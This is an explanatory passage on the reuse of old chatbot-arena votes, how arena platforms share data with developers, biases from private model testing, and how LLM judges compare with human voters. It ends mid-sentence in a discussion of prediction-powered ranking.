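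Keeping the old data did no harm when Meta added new batches. The December reward model predicted 74.2% of choices in both the September and December batches of saved conversations. Nie and colleagues credit this partly to keeping the annotators' instructions consistent. A developer can therefore keep old comparisons in its training data, but shouldn't expect them to predict preferences about a new model's replies.

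### What weak answers can still teach

Old answers can be useful as contrasts even when they are poor examples to copy. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback after removing answers by stronger models. Training it to copy the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1. Using DPO instead to train it to prefer those answers over worse ones raised the score to 64.5.

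A simpler experiment shows why. A smaller Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. When Geng and colleagues trained it to copy answers with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. When they trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, the average rose to 81.1. The model had learned from the preferences that more headings were better, and it went far beyond the number in the examples.

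That is encouraging if the winning answers are more accurate, but risky if they just have more bold text. An archive in which voters slightly favour formatting could lead a new model to use far more of it than any voter wanted.

The choice of models in the archive affects this risk. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied preference data in which a larger model always supplies the preferred answer and a smaller one the rejected answer. If the two models use a stylistic feature at rates p₁ and p₂, a rule that looks only at that feature identifies the preferred answer with this accuracy:

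$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_1 - p_2|$$

If the larger model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the rule is right 75% of the time. A model in training can learn to write headings without learning anything about quality. Curci and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B, a small model, on data from many models and raised its average score by 4.8 points. Training it on data from a single pair of models lowered the score by 0.1 points, averaged over several pairs.

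Arena archives have an advantage here because they include many models, and the same model wins some battles and loses others. A developer who keeps only the votes on two well-known models loses much of that advantage. Even with many models, voters' own taste for formatting still affects the votes.

Sometimes standard training can't extract what is useful in old feedback. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to improve a newer translation model using corrections that human editors at Amazon had made to older systems' translations. The corrected translations were generally worse than the newer model's own, but better in a few respects, such as following the company's style guide. The researchers call this the "stale preference" problem. Standard DPO on 24,000 English-to-Hindi examples did not measurably change the share of translations that passed all seven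 quality checks.

Their modified method makes the model less likely to produce either old translation, especially the uncorrected one, and penalises it for becoming less likely to write its own original translation. It also limits how far the model can change at each word fragment. The share of translations passing every check rose by 14.9 points according to a language model and 13.8 according to professional translators. Style improved, but the share passing the accuracy check fell by 5.4 and 3.5 points respectively. For English to Turkish, where the researchers hadn't selected the most useful corrections, the share passing every check rose by only 4.6 points.

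### What to reuse from an archive

Old votes are safest to use for relative comparisons, as a source of prompts, and for studying behaviour. They still show which of two frozen models people preferred at the time, but retired models and changing prompts make them harder to use in a current ranking. "Both are bad" votes from different periods need correcting before they can be compared.

Old comparisons can also help choose among finished answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models built from a different model than the one being trained, or from unfamiliar prompts, still did well at picking the best of several answers but did worse at guiding reinforcement learning.

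Prompts last longer than votes because developers can collect new answers to them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, lists the sources of 200,000 prompts used in one stage of preference training. More than a third came from three older public collections, WildChat, OpenAssistant and UltraFeedback, and newer models wrote the answers. Prompts still age somewhat. In a test on Meta's users, a measure of engagement among active users was 10.6% higher with a chatbot trained on prompts from the latest model's conversations than with one trained on older prompts. The prompts in this test included the chatbot's earlier replies, so opening questions, which contain no model's text, probably age more slowly.

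When researchers use votes to study behaviour, the votes' age matters only if they apply the findings to today's voters. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) reanalysed 10,794 LMArena votes on creative and everyday questions that didn't depend on technical accuracy. Voters preferred one answer over the other in 78.8% of cases, but the analysis found no single standard they shared.

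LMSYS published its log so that others could reproduce the leaderboard. Because each vote included a date and a voter identifier, Chen and colleagues could later also use the log to study voters' standards.

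## Who receives the votes and what they do with them

A volunteer's vote can end up in a public dataset, with a company whose model took part, or only in the platform's own records. The log LMSYS published left out the prompts and answers, and platforms are much more selective about who receives those.

### How much Arena publishes

Arena used to publish a larger share of its conversations. LMSYS's first release, in July 2023, contained 33,000 conversations, when the site had collected about 53,000 votes. In a later policy, LMSYS (2024) promised to publish 20% of its vote data, including prompts and answers. It held back the rest because developers might otherwise tune their models to the site's questions. Under rules last updated on 30 April 2026, Arena releases "a fraction" and names no percentage.

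The latest large set of text votes is still the one from July 2025. LMArena collected its 140,000 conversations between 17 April and 25 July 2025, so even the newest are more than 16 months old. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists the licence as CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone reuse the data, even commercially, with credit to the source. LMArena's *SearchArena* adds about 24,000 conversations with models that search the web. In April 2026 Arena released the full history of its leaderboards, but that dataset contains scores, not votes or conversations.

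By June 2026 the platform had collected 82 million votes, according to Angelopoulos, so the July 2025 release amounts to about one vote in 590. The comparison is a little unfair because the total includes votes on images and video, while the release covers only 100 days of text.

Comparing the release with the votes from those 100 days would be fairer, but the company's figures conflict. In September 2025 LMArena reported more than 2 million votes a month, which would make the release about 2% of the votes in that period. But it gave its total as just over 3 million in May 2025, and a later page gave 3.5 million. If the site had gained only half a million votes between those two counts, the release would be more than a quarter of them. The totals presumably cover different things, so outsiders can't tell whether Arena still publishes anything like the 20% it once promised.

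Arena itself can use far more votes. In February 2026 it launched Max, a service built on more than 5 million votes that sends each prompt to the model most likely to answer it well.

### compar:IA publishes almost everything

The French government releases compar:IA's data continuously. Termignon and colleagues describe three datasets of conversations, votes and reactions to individual messages. Anyone can download them from the government's data portal under Etalab 2.0, the standard open licence for French public data.

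Before publishing the data, the team uses a language model to check each conversation for personal or sensitive information. If it finds any, the team removes the whole conversation and its votes. This removes about 5% of conversations. The team could mask names and phone numbers instead, but masking can miss details or leave enough context to identify someone. For example, the job title, town and date in a letter contesting a dismissal may be enough to identify its writer. However, removing whole conversations probably excludes some kinds of request, such as help with a CV, more often than others.

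The check can also miss personal details. People can report these through a public form, and the team then deletes them, but it can't delete copies that others have already downloaded. Arena promises in its FAQ to de-identify whatever it shares, and its rules mention automatic tools for removing personal data, but neither document gives the proportion of conversations affected.

Even under an open licence, developers can't train on all of compar:IA's answers. They may use answers from proprietary models, and from some models with published weights, only for analysis and evaluation. In February 2026, 29 of the site's 104 models were proprietary. If the site showed every model equally often, about 48% of pairs would include a proprietary answer, and at least that share of votes would be unusable for methods such as DPO, which train on both answers. The restriction doesn't cover prompts, so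 a developer can still collect new answers to them from a model whose terms allow training.

It is hard to find out who uses the data. By February 2026, 778 people had requested access through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, but the government portal doesn't require a request. When the team surveyed people who had asked for access, only 25 replied. About two thirds were academics and a fifth worked for private companies, and 32% had used the data to train models.

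### What developers receive from Arena

When a model runs on its developer's own servers, Arena has to send the visitor's prompt there to get an answer. The developer therefore sees every prompt its model receives, but not the rival model's answer or the vote unless Arena shares them. If a developer publishes its model's weights and another company runs the model, the developer doesn't automatically receive the prompts.

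*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Cohere, audited about 2 million Arena battles and 243 models to estimate how unequal this access had become. It estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and another 41 models, whose developers also publish how they made them, had received 8.9%.

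These estimates may understate how many prompts the largest developers saw. The shares for proprietary, open-weight and fully open models add up to 100%, so they seem to count model appearances, not battles. Each battle involves two models, so OpenAI's models could have appeared in as many as 41% of battles.

The gap has several causes. Arena showed some models much more often than others. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from Reka, a smaller developer, exceeded 3.3%. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, and open models were somewhat more likely to be among them. Testing several versions of a model at once also brings in more prompts. When Cohere entered three versions instead of one, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

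In its reply, Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because visitors like using them. It also put the share of open models at 40.9%, close to the 38.6% total from Singh and colleagues' two figures for open models. The figures may not be comparable, because LMArena has also said that over 40% of battles "include an open model". If the 40.9% counts battles in that way, open models held a smaller share of the places in battles. Arena's reason for favouring strong models is sensible, but the policy still gives the leading developers more data to help them stay ahead.

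The rules on sharing have loosened as well. In 2024 LMSYS promised to give developers only data that it would later publish. The 2026 rules contain no such limit. Arena now gives developers conversations from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models, and customers of its paid evaluations receive "representative samples of feedback data". Arena tells volunteers in its FAQ that developers may receive their conversations, but not how many each company gets.

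### What training on Arena data can achieve

To estimate how useful the data are, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. They gave each copy the same amount of training but drew 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from Arena battles and the rest from Cohere's own data. Each copy then answered the 500 questions in ArenaHard, a test that Arena's researchers compiled, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. The copies also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

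| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, equivalent to about 205 points on the rating scale against this one opponent. Nearly three quarters of the increase in win rate came with the first 30% of Arena data.

ArenaHard's questions came from Arena's visitors, as did the training examples, so both contain the same kinds of questions from the same kinds of people. A model trained on those examples can learn which subjects come up and what sort of answer suits them, even if it has never seen any of the test questions.

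The live site has this weakness too. Visitors write new prompts every day, but some repeat earlier ones, so a developer with one month's prompts already has a few of the next month's. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

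Because the MMLU scores didn't rise, Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to Arena. But a model can get much better at answering chat questions without learning any new facts, and its MMLU score would barely change. A test on questions from another chatbot's users would have been more informative.

Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions judged by a language model, so the experiment isn't reliable evidence about ratings from human voters. That is a fair objection to using 112% as a forecast. However, Arena has since shown that training on its votes can help a model on a live leaderboard. In October 2026 it reported that it had trained image models on 5 million of its votes, combined with rewards for meeting written criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on the human-voted text-to-image leaderboard. The written criteria may have contributed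 to that result, and results for images may not carry over to text.

### Why the best of many private tests looks too good

Developers can also use votes to choose which version of a model to release. Arena shows each unreleased version under a codename, gives the developer the results privately and then removes the version. The developer can release the one with the best score and keep the others secret. At the site's two-year mark, LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 such tests and 400 public models. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues traced 27 private versions to Meta and 10 to Google.

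Suppose a developer tests 50 versions that are all equally good. Chance will push some scores up and others down, and the developer will pick one that chance pushed up. With n decisive votes against evenly matched opponents, the typical error of a rating (its standard error) is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6.3 points. The highest of 50 such scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, so the winning version looks about 14 points better than it is. The table gives the expected overestimate for other numbers of versions and for 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum.

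| Equal versions tested | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Arena ran its own simulation with real Arena data and found an effect of about 11 points for 50 versions and 3,000 votes. It called the differences negligible in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. A 14-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 52%, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap and the gap is just noise, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would still have gained those places.

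Arena also says that the effect disappears as fresh votes arrive. How quickly depends on whether Arena keeps counting the old ones. A rating based only on votes cast after the developer made its choice has no such bias. If Arena adds 2,000 fresh votes to the 3,000 from the private test, three fifths of the exaggeration remains, or between 8 and 9 points. Getting it below one point would take about 40,000 fresh votes.

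In 2025 Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. It now marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until the model has "enough" fresh votes. The rules don't define "enough" or specify whether the private votes still count afterwards.

The same error occurs on leaderboards without private tests. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls it the winner's curse. Among models of equal ability, those near the top tend to have scores that are too high, and those near the bottom tend to have scores that are too low. The paper proposes correcting the scores and publishing how likely each model is to hold each rank. Private testing makes the error worse because one developer can take many chances at a high score while another takes only one.

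### When the versions really differ

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from their own simulation. One passage in their paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, and another gives about 100 points for ten. The simulation assumed that the versions differed in true strength. *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that Singh and colleagues chose the size of those differences arbitrarily and didn't separate their effect from that of luck.

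Separating luck from real differences between versions shows why the sides reach such different conclusions. Suppose the true ratings of 20 versions of a model have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each version receives 3,000 votes. On average, the top scorer will appear about 39 points better than the mean of all the versions. Only about 4 of those points are luck, so with fresh votes it would still be about 35 points ahead.

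Arena sees nothing wrong with those 35 points because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the versions may differ mainly in how well they suit Arena's voters. A developer can move up the ranking by choosing a version that is chattier or uses more bold text, without making the model any more capable. Developers that test only one version can't do this, so their models may rank lower even if they are just as good.

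The size of the effect depends on how much private versions typically differ, and there is very little public evidence on this. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of Aya Vision 32B that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The 38-point difference has a margin of error of about 34 points, so the versions probably differed, but the true gap could be small.

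The sides also disagree about who could run such tests. Arena says that any developer may test as many versions as the site has capacity for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The policy was public by then, but it didn't mention testing several versions at once. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and suspect that only some developers knew such testing was possible. Arena answered that it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. According to Singh and colleagues, Cohere had never tested privately before their study, and the four private versions they counted for the company were part of their experiment. The current rules explicitly allow all developers to test multiple versions.

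### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Arena's leaderboard. People who downloaded it were puzzled to find it worse than models ranked below it. Arena's visitors had judged a different version, called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental".

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles so people could read the answers themselves, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its rules.

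The ranking was misleading because readers took it to describe a model they could download. Fresh votes wouldn't have solved this problem. Visitors may really have preferred the experimental version, in which case more votes would only have confirmed its high rating. Meta tested its 27 private versions leading up to the release, but Singh and colleagues couldn't see their scores, so it isn't clear how much the tests contributed to Maverick's rank.

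Under Arena's current rules, a developer can have a model ranked before its general release only if it confirms in writing that the public version will be identical and releases that version within two weeks of the score. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. Once Arena has begun testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or withhold the result.

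Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked. It hasn't adopted their two main proposals on private testing, which were to publish every private score and to limit each developer to a fixed number of versions at a time, such as three. Under Arena's rules, developers can also choose a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation) without publishing it. A developer could use the prompt to make answers more appealing to Arena's voters, and customers using the same model elsewhere would get different answers.

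### What volunteers gain from open data

Volunteers who give away their votes have an interest in knowing how those votes are used. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether a ranking follows from the votes when the records aren't public. Singh and colleagues had to collect 5,800 battles from the site themselves to find out which companies were testing privately. Open data also gives small developers, especially those working in languages other than English, material that large companies can collect through their own products.

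Publishing prompts and votes has drawbacks for volunteers too. Once a prompt is public, its author can't take it back. Anyone can study the votes to learn which kinds of answer win, and dishonest voters can use them to imitate ordinary voters.

LMSYS originally worried that developers would train on the published questions. That worry is reasonable but applies unevenly, because a company receives the prompts its models answer whether or not they are published. The developers with the most models on the site have the most data and a strong reason to use it, while a university laboratory has only what Arena releases.

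Arena could remove personal information from conversations and publish them after a fixed delay, say six months. Developers without private access would still lack the latest prompts, but researchers could check the rankings with much more recent data than they have now. Arena could also publish how many conversations it gives each company every month. That would show volunteers who receives their work without revealing anyone's prompts.

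## Replacing votes with AI judgments

A research group that can't get recent votes can ask a language model to compare the answers instead. Researchers call the model an LLM judge and its choices AI feedback. Each comparison takes seconds and costs a fraction of a cent. The choices have the same form as votes, so they can be used to train a reward model or rank models on a leaderboard. They work much better for some kinds of questions than for others. Several methods now combine them with a smaller number of human votes.

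### How a model produces a preference label

The judge receives a prompt, two answers and written instructions. The instructions in *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) have three parts: a task description, the principles to apply, and a few example comparisons. For summaries of forum posts, one principle might be that the better summary leaves out nothing important.

The judge can simply name a winner, but scores carry more information. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, present software that asks the judge to score each answer from 0 to 10 and then converts the scores s_A and s_B into a probability:

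$$P(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.3\,(s_B - s_A)}}$$

If answer A scores 6 and answer B scores 8, the label gives B a 65% chance of being better. The higher-scoring answer gets only 57% when the scores are 10 and 9, but 94% when they are 10 and 1, so near-ties count for less than clear wins.

Many judges favour whichever answer comes first, so the software can show them the pair again in reverse order. If both answers score 7 the second time, that run gives B 50%, and the two runs average 57%.

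Some recent methods split the judgment into stages. In *RightDiff* (2026), a large model first lists the differences between the answers, then writes criteria for the prompt without seeing the answers, checks each answer against the criteria, and picks a winner. *RightDiff* discards any result that misquotes an answer or contradicts the dataset's existing label. This removes a lot of bad reasoning, but it also prevents the method from correcting wrong labels.

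### Written principles and the first AI-labelled datasets

Anthropic introduced the approach in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI. Its researchers wrote a list of principles and had a model choose which of two answers followed them better. They used those labels to train the company's assistant to avoid harmful answers, but still used labels from people to train it to be helpful. In 2023, researchers at Google compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback and got similar results on summaries. The same year, UltraFeedback made AI labels widely available by publishing GPT-4's ratings of answers to about 64,000 prompts.

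Anyone can read the written principles that an AI judge applies, whereas votes come without reasons. But somebody has to choose those principles, and the judge applying them faithfully is not evidence that the public would have chosen the same ones.

### Tasks that need no preference at all

For some tasks, a developer needs neither a human voter nor an AI judge, because a program can check the model's answer. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, the program can compare the model's answer with it. For code, it can run unit tests, which check that the code gives the right output for particular inputs. The model earns a reward, which researchers call a verifiable reward, when its answer passes. This has become a standard way to train models to reason.

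Such a check gives the same result every time, and bold text can't influence it. But it covers only what somebody thought to test, so code can pass and still be hard to maintain. Some tasks, such as writing a condolence letter, have no unit test, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that simple rules often can't capture complex human preferences.

Pairs with one verifiably correct answer are also useful for testing judges. JudgeBench contains such pairs on difficult questions, and random guessing would score 50%. Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 59.8%, while OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, scored 86.2% at its highest effort setting. Raising o3-mini's effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 69% to 90% on reasoning questions, but only from 63% to 67.5% on knowledge questions. More reasoning helps a judge that can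 work out the answer, but it doesn't supply a missing fact. Newer models know more and reason better than these, so the gap between the two kinds of question is more informative than the scores.

### How closely AI labels match human ones

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early study in which strong AI judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat questions. Recent figures are lower. *DSArena* (2026) describes a site where visitors upload data and compare complete analyses by two AI agents. Three judges released in 2026 each labelled 500 of these comparisons and agreed with the visitors 66% to 67% of the time.

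The judges also ranked the 12 models differently from the visitors. The correlation between their rankings and the visitors' ranged from 0.46 to 0.64, where 1 means an identical order. Each model appeared in only about 83 of the comparisons, so chance probably explains some of the mismatch.

Lushtaku and colleagues tested ten judge configurations on English-language votes from LMArena's July 2025 release. Agreement between judge and voter, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.08 to 0.17. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.17 means that they agreed about 58% of the time.

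People do little better than the AI judges. When Lushtaku and colleagues labelled 200 battles themselves, in French and English, their kappa with the votes was 0.2. They write that the judges outperformed them, although the judges' kappa of 0.17 is slightly lower and the samples weren't the same. Much of the disagreement comes from the votes, because even a careful person can't reliably predict which answer one visitor will choose.

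An AI judge can predict a group's opinion better than one person can. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which compares the quality of arguments, a judge matched the majority of human participants 72% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other only 56% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority is easier to match than a single person. If two participants agree 56% of the time, a typical participant would match the majority about two thirds of the time at best, slightly less often than the judge did.

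Replacing votes is harder in languages with little data. Lushtaku and colleagues tested three open judges in every language for which they had at least 100 battles. In three languages, they couldn't rule out that agreement with human votes was no better than chance, and their software excludes those languages by default. Researchers can't run this test in languages with fewer than 100 votes, so they know least about AI labels where human labels are scarcest.

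Taste and values raise a different problem, because there may be no single preference to predict. In the HUMAINE project, Americans under 35 and Britons over 55 ranked some models very differently. An AI judge normally gives one label for both groups. Researchers can tell it to answer as a particular group would, but they need that group's votes to check whether it did.

AI judges are far cheaper than human participants. The judges that Lushtaku and colleagues tested cost between $0.25 and $4.16 per 1,000 labels, while HUMAINE paid its participants about £2,250 per 1,000 comparisons. The cheapest judge, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, tied for the best agreement.

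### Faults in LLM judges

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models from 2024 as judges of one another's answers to 194 prompts, with every pair shown in both orders. Reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases overall and 78.8% for Google's Gemma 2.

Random errors can't explain a contradiction rate above half. A judge that chose at random would contradict itself on half of the pairs, and any real preference between the answers would lower that rate, so position must often have decided the verdict. Averaging the two orders removes the advantage of coming first, but it turns every contradictory pair into a tie, which leaves these judges with a consistent verdict on fewer than half of the pairs. Newer judges may be more consistent, and an operator can check by running each comparison in both orders.

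Judges can also favour models from their own family. This is hard to measure, since a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Alibaba's Qwen look heavily biased and Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, almost neutral, but these scores mostly reflected the quality of the models' answers. Awuni and colleagues instead compared how much support the same family's answers got from their own family's judge and from the other judges. All four families' judges favoured their own family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. The average bias of 6.7 percentage points would put a favoured model about 47 rating points ahead of an equally good one.

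Judges may favor answers from their own model family partly because the text is familiar. Language models assign probabilities to text, and on average these judges assigned each word fragment in their own family's answers about twice the probability they assigned to fragments in other families' answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This suggests that hiding the models' names won't remove all of the bias, though it doesn't prove that familiarity causes it.

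Claims that models favour their own answers need similar care. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments, so that preferring its own answer doesn't count as bias when that answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add a control for question difficulty. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model. If the judge picked the substitute just as often, its mistakes came from the difficulty of the question rather than a preference for its own answers.

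In one test by Roytburg and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave its own answer a 39% chance of being better when it was actually worse. Only about 7 percentage points remained after subtracting the chance it gave other models' bad answers. Across the four earlier studies they reproduced, about half of the results remained statistically significant.

Labelling who produced an answer can itself bias an AI judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which models made selections instead of writing text, so judges couldn't identify their own work by its style. Without labels, judges showed no preference for their own selections. They scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own, even if the label was false, and lower when it was labelled as someone else's. Arenas hide model names from human voters, and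 it makes sense to hide them from AI judges too.

Judges also tend to favour long answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts the typical size of this effect at 10–20% and recommends adjusting for length. This range is only a rough guide because the effect depends on the judge and on how much the answers differ.

Using several AI judges has limited benefit, because they can share the same faults. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, pooled the verdicts of eight judges, which could choose either answer or a tie. On the study's two measures, the majority verdict was 2.7 and 5.3 percentage points less accurate than a single small model trained on human preferences. Huang and colleagues also found that removing a few influential labels changed rankings based on AI judges about as easily as rankings based on crowds.

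### Why agreement with votes is a circular test

Researchers usually call a judge good if it agrees with people. When the people are arena visitors, that standard can reward the wrong judge.

A researcher who selects AI judges by their agreement with human votes could end up preferring a program that counts words to an ideal judge of accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a typical Arena voter picks an answer scoring 10 for accuracy over one scoring 7 only 57% of the time, so an ideal judge of accuracy would agree with voters on 57% of such pairs. By the same estimates, when two answers differ only in length, by one standard deviation, a program that always picked the longer one would agree with voters 60% of the time.

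The comparisons in *DSArena* may contain real examples of this. Its visitors chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, and the judges 56.7% of the time. In 37 comparisons, the judges considered one report more correct and the other better illustrated. The three judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these comparisons, and the visitors chose it in 40.5%.

The judges themselves decided which reports were more correct, so this test is circular in the opposite direction and can't show that the judges were right and the visitors superficial. It is also small, with 15 of 37 visitors choosing the supposedly more correct report. The visitors had brought their own data and questions, and may have learned what they needed from a clear chart.

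Checking an AI judge independently requires labels that depend on neither the crowd nor the judge, such as correct answers to mathematics problems, planted errors and experts' fact-checks. Another option is to test the judge on pairs in which the worse answer has the more impressive formatting, as in the hardest section of RM-Bench, a test for reward models. One leading 70-billion-parameter reward model got 92% of the pairs right when style favoured the better answer and 54% when it favoured the worse one. Comparing its choices only with those of voters who like formatting would have missed this weakness.

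### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

If an AI judge handles easy pairs well, people can concentrate on the rest. The difficulty is finding the judge's mistakes without having people check every pair. *RLTHF* describes a way to do this.

Xu and colleagues have GPT-4o label every pair, then train a reward model on those labels. The reward model learns the patterns that most of the labels follow, so a label is probably right if the model scores the chosen answer much higher than the rejected one. The label is suspect if the scores are close or the rejected answer scores higher. The method automatically reverses the labels that conflict most strongly with the reward model and sends the next most doubtful pairs to people.

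A new reward model then trains on the human labels and on the AI labels that seem safe. Each human label appears several times in the training data so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh the human ones. After a few rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset.

On a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harm, labelling 6% of the pairs by hand raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries of forum posts, labelling 7% by hand raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Repeating the process without any human labels barely changed accuracy. People rarely agree with each other as often as 88% of the time on open-ended comparisons, so the reference labels were probably more consistent than ordinary votes, and the gains in an arena would likely be smaller.

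Xu and colleagues also trained models with DPO on each set of labels. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of the model before this training.

| Labels used in training | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on 6–7% of pairs chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on the 6–7% most doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
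| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

AI labels were almost as good as human ones for summaries but did not help with dialogues, where the labels depend more on values. In both cases, choosing the pairs carefully helped more than adding human labels at random. The mixed labels beat the fully human ones, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their method filtering out noisy labels. However, another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picked the winning answers, so we can't tell from the table whether people would have preferred the same ones.

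### Human checking behind 26 million pairs

The largest public example of mixed labelling is the dataset used to train Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models from the Chinese company Skywork AI. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

The researchers first worked through about a million pairs in eight rounds. Annotators checked some of the labels, and a reward model's mistakes on those pairs showed where it was weak. The researchers then found similar pairs and had several language models label them, using comparable human-checked examples as a guide. They filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human annotators, keeping a pair if its label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-checked data and with at least one other automatic check.

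At its release in July 2025, the best 8-billion-parameter model from this project outperformed every other open reward model, including some almost nine times its size, on seven standard tests. Much of this was due to careful selection of the training pairs. In an early version, adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought no improvement, but a model trained on 290,000 checked pairs (1.8% of the total) beat the previous best open model.

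Liu and colleagues ran a single round in several ways to see which step helped most. Filtering with language models alone raised the average test score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to the gain from language models alone.

How much human labels helped depended on what the annotators were given. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, hardly more than the language models did. Notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points. The gain reached 3.2 points when annotators had search engines, AI assistants and rules requiring them to check facts and have code run. An arena visitor works under much the same conditions as the annotators who added 0.4 points, except that the visitor knows what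 the question was for.

### Correcting AI labels with a sample of votes

Routing produces better training data, but it doesn't give a fair estimate of how often people prefer one model to another, because people see only the doubtful pairs. A leaderboard needs such an estimate but often has too few votes to make it precise. In October 2026, the margins of error on Arena's mathematics leaderboard were so wide that its top model could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

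*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines many AI labels with fewer human votes. An AI judge labels a large pool of comparisons, and people vote on a separate sample, which the judge also labels. The method then corrects the result for the large pool by the difference between the judge's average and the voters' average on the sample.

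Suppose an AI judge compares two models' responses 100,000 times and prefers the first model in 60% of cases. People vote on another 1,000 comparisons, drawn at random from the same kinds of prompt. On those 1,000, the judge prefers the first model 59% of the time and the voters prefer it 55% of the time. The judge overestimates the model's win rate by 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 4 = 56%. Adding 1 point to the voters' 55% gives the same result, because the judge's lower figure on the sample suggests that those prompts were slightly harder for this model than the prompts in the larger pool.

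The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of votes and on how well the judge agrees with voters on each comparison, not on the size of the judge's average error. A few votes would be enough to correct a judge that was too generous by about the same amount every time. The correction is imprecise when the judge is right on average but often disagrees with voters on individual comparisons. The 100,000 AI labels contribute an error of only about 0.3 points.

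With 1,000 votes, the 95% margins of error are as follows.

| Method | Judge agrees with 67% of votes | Judge agrees with 85% of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Votes alone | ±3.1 points | ±3.1 points |
| Full correction | ±3.6 points | ±2.4 points |
| Weighted correction | ±2.9 points | ±2.2 points |

At 67% agreement, about the level in *DSArena*, the full correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. Sargent and colleagues avoid this by giving the judge's labels a weight λ:

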